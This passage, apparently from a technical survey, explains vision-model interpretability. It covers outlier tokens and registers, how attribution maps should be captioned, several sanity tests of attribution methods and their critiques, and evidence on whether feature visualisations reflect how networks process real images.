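Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the network can use as storage. Models trained with registers had no high-norm patches. With registers, a method that locates objects using DINOv2's features improved from 35% to 55% on one dataset, but the same method using OpenCLIP's features fell from 39% to 37%. Adding registers requires training the model again from scratch. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by moving the outliers into an extra token when the model runs, which cleaned up the maps and left ImageNet accuracy unchanged. Setting the responsible neurons to zero instead reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the stored information is useful to the network. Some popular models still come without registers.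 *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that outliers are much more severe in SigLIP2, a widely used image and text model, and reduces them with a version of Jiang and colleagues' method.

Registers correct the token norms, but the map may still fail to show where the object is. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, scored each patch by the cosine similarity between its token and the class token, a measure that ignores vector length. The highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the labelled object in 42.7% of images for a standard vision transformer, 41.5% for one with registers and 68.4% for a ResNet. Covering the top-scoring half of the patches did not reduce accuracy, while covering low-scoring patches reduced it sharply, so the high scores did not mark the evidence that the network needed. Shi and colleagues think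 that training on whole-image labels lets the network spread information about the object into the background. When they build the network's image summary by averaging, in each channel, only the patches with the most stable values, the high scores move towards the objects.

Ma and colleagues (November 2026) trace the outliers to patches that draw too much information from the class token. In DINOv2-L, the affected patches first showed unusual attention to the class token around block 13, and this attention peaked at block 15. Their norms rose sharply from about block 17, and the class token's attention began to concentrate on them slightly later. To test whether the early attention was a cause, Ma and colleagues limited how much any patch could attend to the class token. Tighter limits produced lower outlier norms, and blocking this attention completely reduced the average from 523 to 124.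 This is good evidence that the attention helps cause the high norms, but 124 is still more than twice the norm of other patches, so something else must contribute. Blocking the attention requires no retraining, and they also describe two stronger repairs that alter the model's weights.

### What to print with a map

A reader can judge the strength of a response only if the map comes with a few numbers. The caption should name the quantity, for example "activation of channel 3b:379 after the ReLU" or "contribution to the 'dog' logit". It should give the values at both ends of the colour scale, show where zero falls, and say whether the limits come from this image or from a dataset. It should also say whether the software removed negative values or capped large ones.

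Activations have no natural scale, so an activation map also needs the channel's usual range. Suppose a channel fires at 11% of positions, and its activations there follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100. A caption could read: "Colours run from 0 to 470, which 0.1% of positions in the dataset exceed. The peak here is 40, which 7% exceed." The reader can then see that the response is fairly ordinary, even though the peak might have looked bright red if the colours had been scaled to this map alone.

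To interpret an attribution map for a class, a reader needs the class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. A region that contributes 0.5 to a logit of 12.4 could decide the prediction if the next class has a logit of 12.1, but it makes little difference if the next class has a logit of 4.

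## Testing whether an attribution map reflects the network

An attribution map can have a complete caption and still misrepresent the network. People tend to trust a map that marks the dog in a photograph of a dog, but the network may have relied on the grass. Leavitt and Morcos argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that attractive pictures easily give a false sense of understanding, and that researchers should subject their methods to tests they could fail.

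Attribution maps are hard to test because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. The usual solution is to change the network or the image in a way that should have a predictable effect on the map, then check for that effect.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map stays the same after this, it can't depend on what the network learned. They worked in stages:

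1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the last layer and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the layer before it as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

For Inception v3, a later version of InceptionV1, this took 17 stages. A second test used networks trained on small images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images.

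| Method | What happened when the weights became random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the map changed |
| Grad-CAM | the map changed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | the signs changed almost at once, but the object's outline stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | the map hardly changed |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Guided backpropagation gave positive attributions to most of a handwritten digit even for a network trained on shuffled labels.

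Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network. A small example shows why arbitrary weights can produce edges. A filter with weights 1, −2 and 1.5 slides along a long row of pixels that are 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the target is the sum of the filter's activations after the ReLU. The pre-activation is positive in every window except the one containing 1, 3, 3, where it is 1 − 6 + 4.5 = −0.5. In the flat areas, each pixel has a gradient of 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5. Each of the three pixels in the inactive window is missing one weight from that sum, so their gradients are −0.5, 2.5 and −1, and the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

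Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the outline for a different reason. The first multiplies by the pixel's value and the second by its difference from a baseline, so with a black baseline both give a black pixel zero whatever the weights are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also found that this multiplication carries the image's structure into the map and makes maps from different weights look alike.

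### Objections to the randomisation test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of this work in a short paper, *A Note about*. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black, so they get zero in every map. Rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps order the pixels, counts these shared zeros as agreement. If two lists have zeros in the same half of their positions and unrelated random positive numbers in the rest, their rank correlation is above 0.8.

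When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. Multiplying the image by random numbers gave about the same value. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero as the randomisation went on. The sum of the attributions also shrank because the logit was falling, but this was invisible in the pictures because each used its own colour scale.

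These results support the values that integrated gradients computes more strongly than they support the usual images of those values. A viewer still can't tell from an unsigned map showing the outline of a bird whether the network was trained.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to another similarity measure in the test, the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a patch A of one map and the same patch B of another, it is

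SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose the averages are equal and both variances are 1. A covariance of 0.8 then gives an SSIM of about 0.8, and a covariance of 0 gives almost 0. Random noise has a covariance of about 0 with anything, so a method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would pass with a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

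Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to remove this advantage by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the maps. Gradient methods did worse, as expected, while guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

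The order of randomisation also matters because starting at the output leaves the early layers intact until the end. Binder and colleagues show that strongly activated channels then tend to keep dominating the output. Suppose ten channels have an activation of 10, another ten have an activation of 1, and the weights that combine them are random with an average of zero. If the strong channels' total contribution is positive, the weak channels' total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. With an activation of 2 instead of 10 in the strong channels, this rises to about 15%. A faithful map should therefore keep marking many of the same places, and a map that changes completely may be less accurate than one that changes little.

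ResNets make this effect stronger because each block adds its output to its input, so information can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals. The map also barely changed, which was correct because the logits had barely changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that trained and random networks can give similar maps because of the choice of task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so both networks may give maps of it, and the trained network's map would be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, each image paired an object from one group of five classes with an object from a second group, and only the first object determined the label. A ResNet18 learned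 this task with 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked only the relevant object for this network and both objects for a random one.

Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on the weights. However, the evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, and on ordinary photographs people could still mistake a random network's map for a trained one's.

Hedström and colleagues also propose a version that avoids both SSIM and the choice of which layers to randomise first. It randomises the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the map's values rises relative to its original level. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few bins of a histogram and high when they spread evenly. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of (2.5 − 2.0)/2.0 = 0.25. This version ranked ten attribution methods very differently from the original test, and placed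 guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. In some settings, methods such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked slightly below a map of random numbers, so there is little reason to trust the rankings.

The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method passes if the test only checks whether the weights affect the map at all. Binder and colleagues think the test should check only that. Such a test is weak, because it would pass a map that was mostly edge detection with a small contribution from the network.

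Low correlations in the original procedure show that the maps depend on the network's weights, but the maps could still mark the wrong regions. Researchers continue to draw stronger conclusions from such results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the procedure to a new kind of vision transformer, finds low correlations, and takes them as a sign that the model uses the marked regions.

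### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, kept the network's behaviour the same and changed how it receives the image. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network with the same weights, adjusting the biases of the first layer to cancel the shift. If m is the number added to the input x, a unit's pre-activation becomes

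w · (x + m) + (b − w · m) = w · x + b

Both networks give the same output for every digit, so Kindermans and colleagues think their maps should match.

For example, a unit with a weight of 2 and a bias of 1 has a pre-activation of 2 for a pixel of 0.5. Shifting the pixel to −0.5 and raising the bias to 3 keeps the pre-activation at 2. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but the gradient times the input changes from 1 to −1.

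The gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test by giving identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

Integrated gradients passes the shift test with a black baseline because the baseline moves with the image. If the image x and the baseline x′ both shift by m, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′, so the map stays the same for any shift. Keeping the baseline at zero instead compares the image with black before the shift and with white after it.

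Kindermans and colleagues could still make the black baseline fail by adding a checkerboard pattern to every image instead of a single number. The baseline, set to the lowest pixel value, was then a uniform colour that no longer corresponded to black in the original images, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. The same reply applies, since a black image is now encoded as the checkerboard, but that reply only helps people who know how the images were encoded and choose the baseline to match.

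The choice of baseline can easily go wrong. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but it gives no credit to a pixel whose value is zero. Many networks subtract the average colour before the first layer, so in those networks the pixels that get no credit are a shade of grey.

Matching the encoding still leaves open which baseline is right. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a network that predicts a patient's risk from measurements such as blood sugar. With a baseline of zero, a blood sugar of zero would get no attribution, although that level would be fatal. For photographs, the article tries a baseline that makes every pixel as different as possible from the original. Pixels of any colour can then receive attribution, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it hardly represents "nothing there". A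 blurred copy is a more natural choice, though it gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours.

Passing this test says little about quality. Guided backpropagation passed, although its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights.

### Cutting the network off from part of the image

A more direct test takes a network that cannot use part of the image, so any credit a map gives to that part must be a mistake. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built one from VGG16, whose last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 positions, followed by fully connected layers. They set the weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to zero and kept them there throughout training. The receptive fields of the other five rows extend further down the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the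 image, have no path to the output. They call this region the dead zone.

The network put 66.5% of ImageNet validation images in the right class, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the block. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of test images, each with one object in the dead zone and another of the same class above it. One set combined ImageNet photographs and the other came from a generative model. To score a map, they divided its length in the dead zone (the square root of the sum of its squared values) by its length over the whole image. A shorter version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, appeared in 2025 and gives these results, multiplied by 100:

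| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The correct score is zero. Only HiResCAM achieves it, because it keeps a separate gradient for each position, and the gradients in the blocked rows are zero. With the other methods, a channel that counts towards the class at the top of the image is also highlighted at the bottom.

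Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is based on lengths, so the dead zone held only about 5% of the map's squared values (0.227² = 0.05). A uniform map would score 49. Grad-CAM therefore marked the dead zone much less than the rest of the image, but still enough to highlight an object that could not have affected the result. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map, which is less surprising because it extracts the main pattern in the activations without using the class.

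Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a small network with random weights, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive even at positions the network cannot use. The proof adds less than the experiment does, because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which would make any random map positive on average. For example, a value equally likely to be 1 or −1 averages 0.5 after that step.

This network exaggerates a difference between positions that is usually smaller. The test, like Draelos and Carin's criticism of Grad-CAM, is a good reason to avoid the method on networks like VGG16. It hardly applies to last-layer maps from an ordinary ResNet, where every position has the same gradient.

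*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) applies the same idea to a grid of several images. Each image has its own classifier, which the other images cannot influence, so any attribution for that classifier outside its own image is an error. Researchers can use this setup to compare maps from different layers of a network as well as from different methods.

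### Training the network again

Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different weights, because training starts from random values and takes the images in a random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand measured how much this affects the maps in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*. They trained 30 copies of a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes, all with an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%, and computed a map from each copy for the same image. At every pixel, they took the average μ of the 30 maps and the standard deviation σ. The signal-to-noise ratio is

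SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where the bars again mean the length of a map written out as a list. A ratio of 1 means that the variation between copies is as large as what they have in common. For the gradient it was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the shared part. They repeated this with other networks and methods:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
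| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| SHAP (estimates Shapley values) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Some of the low values are close to what noise alone would give. The average of 30 maps of pure noise isn't exactly zero, so their ratio would be 1/√30, or about 0.18. The ratio for SHAP on small images with a VGG19 was 0.25.

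Averaging the maps of several networks divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks raise the ratio about 5.5 times, and the gradient's 0.59 becomes 3.2. This requires training 30 networks. Starting them all from the same weights and varying only the order of the images is not enough, because the ratio then rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. Woerl and colleagues also averaged the gradients of 20 networks during activation maximisation for a class, and judged the resulting pictures often cleaner and more complete.

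Whether to average attribution maps across networks depends on what one wants to explain. Suppose one network recognises spaniels by the ears and another by the coat. Their maps should differ, and their average describes neither network. A hospital that wants to know why its own classifier flagged a scan needs the map for that classifier. A researcher who uses classifiers to find out which features of a tissue sample predict a disease needs the average instead, because a feature that appears in only one network's map may be an accident of training. Woerl and colleagues are interested in this second use, and they stress that the variation between networks doesn't make the individual maps wrong.

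A high ratio does not prove quality either. An edge detector does not use the network, so its output would be identical for all 30 copies and its ratio would be infinite. Part of last-layer Grad-CAM's lead may come from its coarse grid, which has only 4 by 4 positions in a ResNet18 for images of this size. Random noise does well on the weight-randomisation test and badly on this one, while an edge detector does the reverse, so it makes sense to run both.

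### Removing what the map marks

If a map correctly identifies which parts of an image matter, removing those parts should lower the class score more than removing others. The deletion test ranks image regions by attribution, replaces them one at a time from the highest down, and records how fast the score falls.

Binder and colleagues ran a version of this test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions, each up to 15 pixels wide, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation did poorly in the randomisation test, and they wrote their paper mainly to explain this contradiction.

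As with occlusion, the altered images are unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the patches disrupt the network's processing rather than because they remove evidence. Binder and colleagues chose blurring over random patches because it preserves the colours and looks less out of place, but they accept that another replacement would give different results.

Blurring may also favour methods that rank edges and textures first, such as guided backpropagation. It hardly changes a smooth area such as a clear sky, so blurring the areas these methods rank first will usually do more damage, even if the network relied on the colour of the sky. Running the test on the output of an edge detector would show how much of guided backpropagation's lead comes from this bias.

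One way to avoid testing a classifier on unfamiliar images is to train a new one on images altered in the same way. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2018 under the name RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), and *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels from every training image, trains a new classifier on the result, and measures how far the accuracy falls.

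But the accuracy now belongs to a different network. If the original recognised dogs by their ears and the map correctly marked the ears, the new network can learn to use the tail instead, and the accuracy may hardly drop. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole is good evidence of a bird. In both cases a correct map would score poorly.

### What no complete and linear method can guarantee

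These tests detect faults in particular methods. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model.

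The theorem limits how well an attribution can show whether the output would rise if a feature increased slightly. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as neural networks easily are, no rule for reading the attribution is better than guessing in the worst case. The guaranteed rates of correct "yes" answers and correct "no" answers add up to at most 100%, a total that always answering "yes" also achieves.

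For a model with one input, completeness alone is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Model F rises by 0.5 per unit, so its output goes from 0 to 1. Model G rises from 0 to 3 at an input of 1, then falls by 2 per unit, so it also ends at 1. Both outputs change by 1, so any complete method gives the input an attribution of 1 for both models. Yet increasing the input slightly would raise F and lower G. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this kind of argument to models with many inputs.

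The attribution of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input. The theorem concerns what people infer from that number about changes they haven't tried. It covers the worst case among all models in the class, so it doesn't show how often trained image networks behave like G. It also doesn't apply to methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient. The gradient is 0.5 for F and −2 for G, which correctly predicts the effect of a slight increase but not of a large one.

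Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing it by running the model repeatedly. To find out whether a classifier needs the grass to recognise a dog, one could put the same dog on sand, snow and carpet and compare the logits. The new images have to look natural, as in the deletion test, but this approach doesn't require an attribution map.

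## Testing whether a feature visualisation shows how real images are processed

A feature visualisation is an image, so researchers can feed it to the network like a photograph and record the activations it produces in the layers leading to the unit it was made for. If a visualisation made for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate many of the same detectors as photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Don't trust your eyes* and found that ordinary feature visualisations fail it in most of InceptionV1.

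### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested the units of the last layer, because each of them has a known class. The check works as follows:

1. Make several visualisations for a class with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
2. Run them through the network, along with photographs of the same class, and record every activation in every layer.
3. In each layer, compute the Spearman correlation between the activations from a visualisation and those from a photograph, and average over many such pairs.
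4. Do the same for pairs of photographs of one class, and for pairs of photographs of different classes.

The Spearman correlation compares the order of two lists of numbers. Suppose a photograph gives five cells of a layer activations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 30. An image that gives them 0, 20, 50, 90 and 300 has a correlation of 1 with the photograph, because the order is the same. If the image instead gives them 0, 300, 50, 90 and 20, the correlation drops to 0.1, because the second and fifth cells have swapped ranks.

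Unrelated photographs can also have correlated activations, since some channels fire on almost anything. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescale the result:

score = (V − D) / (S − D)

V is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of their class, S is the average between photographs of the same class, and D is the average between photographs of different classes. If S is 0.40, D is 0.30 and V is 0.32, the score is 0.2. A score of 1 means a visualisation is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of other classes are.

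Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, activations for photographs of cats were about as similar to those for cat visualisations as to those for photographs of pizzas. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of their order, gave the same pattern.

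### What a score near zero means

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that the network could process a good visualisation differently from photographs in the earliest layers, but they expect similar processing in the middle and later layers, which *Feature Visualization* describes as detecting parts of objects and more complex things. The rise in similarity towards the last layers is weak evidence that the network processes the visualisations like natural images, because the optimisation directly increased the class's logit, which those layers feed into.

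To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail the check, they repeated it with baselines from two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only classes that ImageNet lacks. In both sets, the network still processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than it processed a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph, except in the last few layers.

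This control compared NINCO photographs only with other NINCO photographs, so it shows that photographs of unfamiliar things resemble each other. It doesn't show how an unfamiliar kind of picture of a familiar thing would score. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a more direct test.

Layout may also lower the score. The comparison is made cell by cell, so two images that activate the same channels in different places can have a low correlation. For example, cats tend to be near the middle of a photograph, while a visualisation may have cats' faces all over it. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would remove this effect, which is probably largest in the early layers because their grids are finer.

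Even a faithful visualisation might not score 1. Photographs of cows share grass as well as cows, so a visualisation that correctly left out the grass would score lower. A score near 0 in the middle of the network is harder to explain this way, because horns and hide should make the visualisation at least somewhat more like a photograph of a cow than one of a pizza.

A misleading picture can also pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well, but people would mistake the unit for a cow detector. Geirhos and colleagues therefore consider a good score necessary but not sufficient for trusting a visualisation.

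*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) gives separate evidence that an optimised image can produce the same result as a photograph through different processing. The method starts with a white canvas and makes sparse edits until a network's output for the canvas is close to its output for a chosen photograph. The paper then gradually blends the edited canvas into the photograph. If the canvas were a weak version of the photograph, the similarity to the photograph's output should keep rising during the blend, but it often dropped sharply before recovering. Blending two photographs of the same thing might also produce a dip, so that comparison would be a useful control.

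### The activation gap

Visualisations also tend to activate units more strongly than photographs do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the two for 45 channels spread over the nine Inception modules of InceptionV1. The synthetic images almost always produced activations about ten times as large as those from the channel's most activating photographs in a set of 50,000. In Bladon and Bent's brain model, an optimised face had about four times the predicted response of a photographed one. They point out that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. The optimiser has found an input that produces stronger face-selective responses in the model than photographs can.

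Part of the tenfold gap may arise because synthetic images repeat a feature many times. Borowski and colleagues averaged each channel's activation over all positions. If a feature fills a tenth of a photograph and the synthetic image repeats it everywhere, the average rises tenfold even though no position responds more strongly than the feature did in the photograph. Reporting the largest single activation as well would distinguish an unusually strong response from an ordinary one repeated many times.

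To close the gap, Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation as soon as the activation matched that of the most strongly activating photographs. The resulting images had much less colour contrast, looked no more like photographs, and hardly resembled meaningful features. With this method, then, the images become readable only at activations higher than real images produce.

Excessively high activation is not the only problem with optimised images. Zhou and colleagues tuned MACO, which fixes the contrast of every wave in the image, to reach about the same activation as the four ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most. The resulting pictures often still contained fine-grained artefacts.

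Zhou and colleagues explain this by the difference between the best example and a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost every real sequence has around 60. The most likely sequence becomes even less typical as the number of tosses grows. An image has far more than 100 numbers, so the one that scores highest on activation plus a regulariser can be very unlike the images that normally activate the unit.

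The activation gap and the low similarity scores probably have a common cause, but the gap does not directly produce the low scores. Multiplying every activation in a layer by ten does not change the Spearman correlation, as in the example with five cells, or the cosine and Pearson measures. The scores are low because the visualisations activate a different mixture of cells. Measuring the score at several points during an optimisation run would show whether the mixture becomes less natural as the activation increases.

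The size of the gap also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that the activations from visualisations and photographs were closer together in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For some of its units, a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the visualisation.

### What the extremes leave open

Even perfect visualisations may not be enough to reliably predict a unit's activation for other images. Suppose someone knows the images that activate a unit most and least, and both activations. If they guess that any other image's activation is halfway between the two, they are never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for many kinds of function, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

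Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 illustrate the problem:

f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f and g are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and both increase throughout the range between. But at x = 0.5, f is 0.001 and g is 0.999. Someone who knew only the values at x = 0 and x = 1 could not tell which function they had. If they guessed 0.5 for the value at x = 0.5, they would be wrong by about 0.5 for either function, and any other guess would be worse for one of them.

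If x measures how closely a shape resembles a perfect curve, f describes a strict detector that reaches half its maximum only at x = 0.93. A detector described by g would have the same feature visualisation but reaches half its maximum at x = 0.07, so it responds strongly to almost anything with a slight bend.

The proof uses even simpler functions. If the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1, the functions are ReLU(2x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). At x = 0.5, the first is 0 and the second is 1. Each needs only one ReLU, so the theorem does not depend on functions that no network would learn.

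The table shows what the two extremes are guaranteed to reveal if one also knows what kind of function the unit computes.

| Kind of function | Its value for other inputs | Whether that value is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | yes |
| Straight line, one input | yes | yes |
| Weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | no | no |
| Slope never above a known limit | no | only if the limit is low |
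| Convex (never above the straight line between two of its points) | no | no |
| Always rising or always falling | no | no |
| Made of straight pieces | no | no |
| Neural network, including one trained to minimise its average error | no | no |

Visualisations may not determine how a unit responds to other images, even when the unit is only a weighted sum of several inputs. Take two pixels with values between 0 and 1, and suppose the unit's maximum is 1 at (1, 0) and its minimum is 0 at (0, 1). Both x₁ and 1 − x₂ fit, but at (1, 1) x₁ is 1 and 1 − x₂ is 0. The same picture could be the visualisation of either unit, although one responds to a bright first pixel and the other to a dark second pixel. Limiting the length of the image vector instead of the range of its pixels avoids this, because the best image is then proportional to the weights, as in the earlier two-pixel example.

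The limit on slope must be quite strict. A function that goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 must be a straight line if its slope cannot exceed 1. Once the slope can reach 2, both of the ReLU functions above are possible. A lower limit on slope goes with greater resistance to adversarial examples, so visualisations may be more reliable for networks trained to resist them.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether people find units easier to interpret when the units are closer to linear. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during optimisation. People scored higher on units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps (the correlation between angle and score was −0.36). A second measure, which compared the whole optimisation path with a straight line, did not correlate with the scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary,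 and the result depends on how many steps they count.

### How far the criticism reaches

The theorem describes the worst case. For every unit that a visualisation describes well, there is another possible function that has the same extremes but behaves differently, though that function may never occur in a trained network. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how often training produces misleading units. They point out that people using visualisations can predict better than chance which of two photographs activates a unit more. This is consistent with the theorem, since people's assumptions may hold for the units that training usually produces.

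Results for the units studied so far are mixed. The visualisation of 3b:379 is a fair guide to its weak responses, but nobody could have inferred from a picture of a flag that CLIP's East Africa neuron also responds to ethnicity.

The conclusion drawn from the similarity check is broader than its evidence. The check covered ten classes in one network, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that other networks might give different results. It also used only last-layer units, whereas researchers mostly use feature visualisation on hidden channels, whose purpose they don't know. A channel in module 3b has few layers before it, so there are fewer places where its visualisation could be processed differently from a photograph. One could extend the check to such a channel by using photographs that activate it strongly instead of photographs of a class.

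The researchers who developed these visualisations warned in *Feature Visualization* that the method alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding, and they advised people to look at dataset examples as well. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and recommend using visualisations to suggest what a unit does and other methods to confirm it. They also show that someone can alter a network so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy hardly changes.

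Dataset examples would easily pass the similarity check because they are photographs. Whether they address the problem the theorem identifies depends on which ones people choose. Geirhos and colleagues note that two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still differ close to those peaks, so adding only the most activating photographs doesn't help much. Photographs from the middle of the activation range are more useful, just as a single measurement at x = 0.5 is enough to tell f from g.

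### Starting from a real image

Hamblin and colleagues, in *Feature Accentuation* (2024), try to keep the optimised image close to the way the network processes a real one. Their method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the chosen unit. It maximises

f(T(x)) − λ ‖h(T(x)) − h(T(x₀))‖

Here x₀ is the photograph, x is the image as it changes, f is the unit's activation, and h is the list of all activations in a chosen earlier layer. T is a random crop with added noise, the same for both images. The first term pushes the unit's activation up, and the second penalises differences between the two images' activations in the earlier layer. In the tests on class logits, each run took 100 steps with 16 random crops per step, and the penalty compared activations in module 3a.

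They measure the difference in a hidden layer because pixel differences can be misleading. For example, one four-pixel image might be 0.5 everywhere, another 0.6 everywhere, and a third might alternate between the two values. The plain images are 0.2 apart, but the striped image is only 0.14 from each of them, even though it looks the most different. A penalty on pixel differences therefore lets the optimiser cover the background with faint patterns. A penalty in an early layer discourages these patterns because the layer contains edge detectors that respond to stripes.

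If the penalty strength λ is too low, the image drifts away from the photograph, and if it is too high, nothing visible changes. The range that works differed between InceptionV1 and VGG11 but hardly varied from one photograph to another, so one search per network and layer is usually enough. The layer also matters, because a penalty on a very deep layer let the optimiser add distorted features across the whole image.

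Hamblin and colleagues tested the method with a version of the check that uses Pearson correlation. They took 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes, accentuated each one towards its own class, and compared the results with the other photographs of that class. With a moderate λ, the accentuated images were on average more similar to those photographs than the photographs were to each other. When λ was 0, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations, so starting from a photograph is not enough without the penalty.

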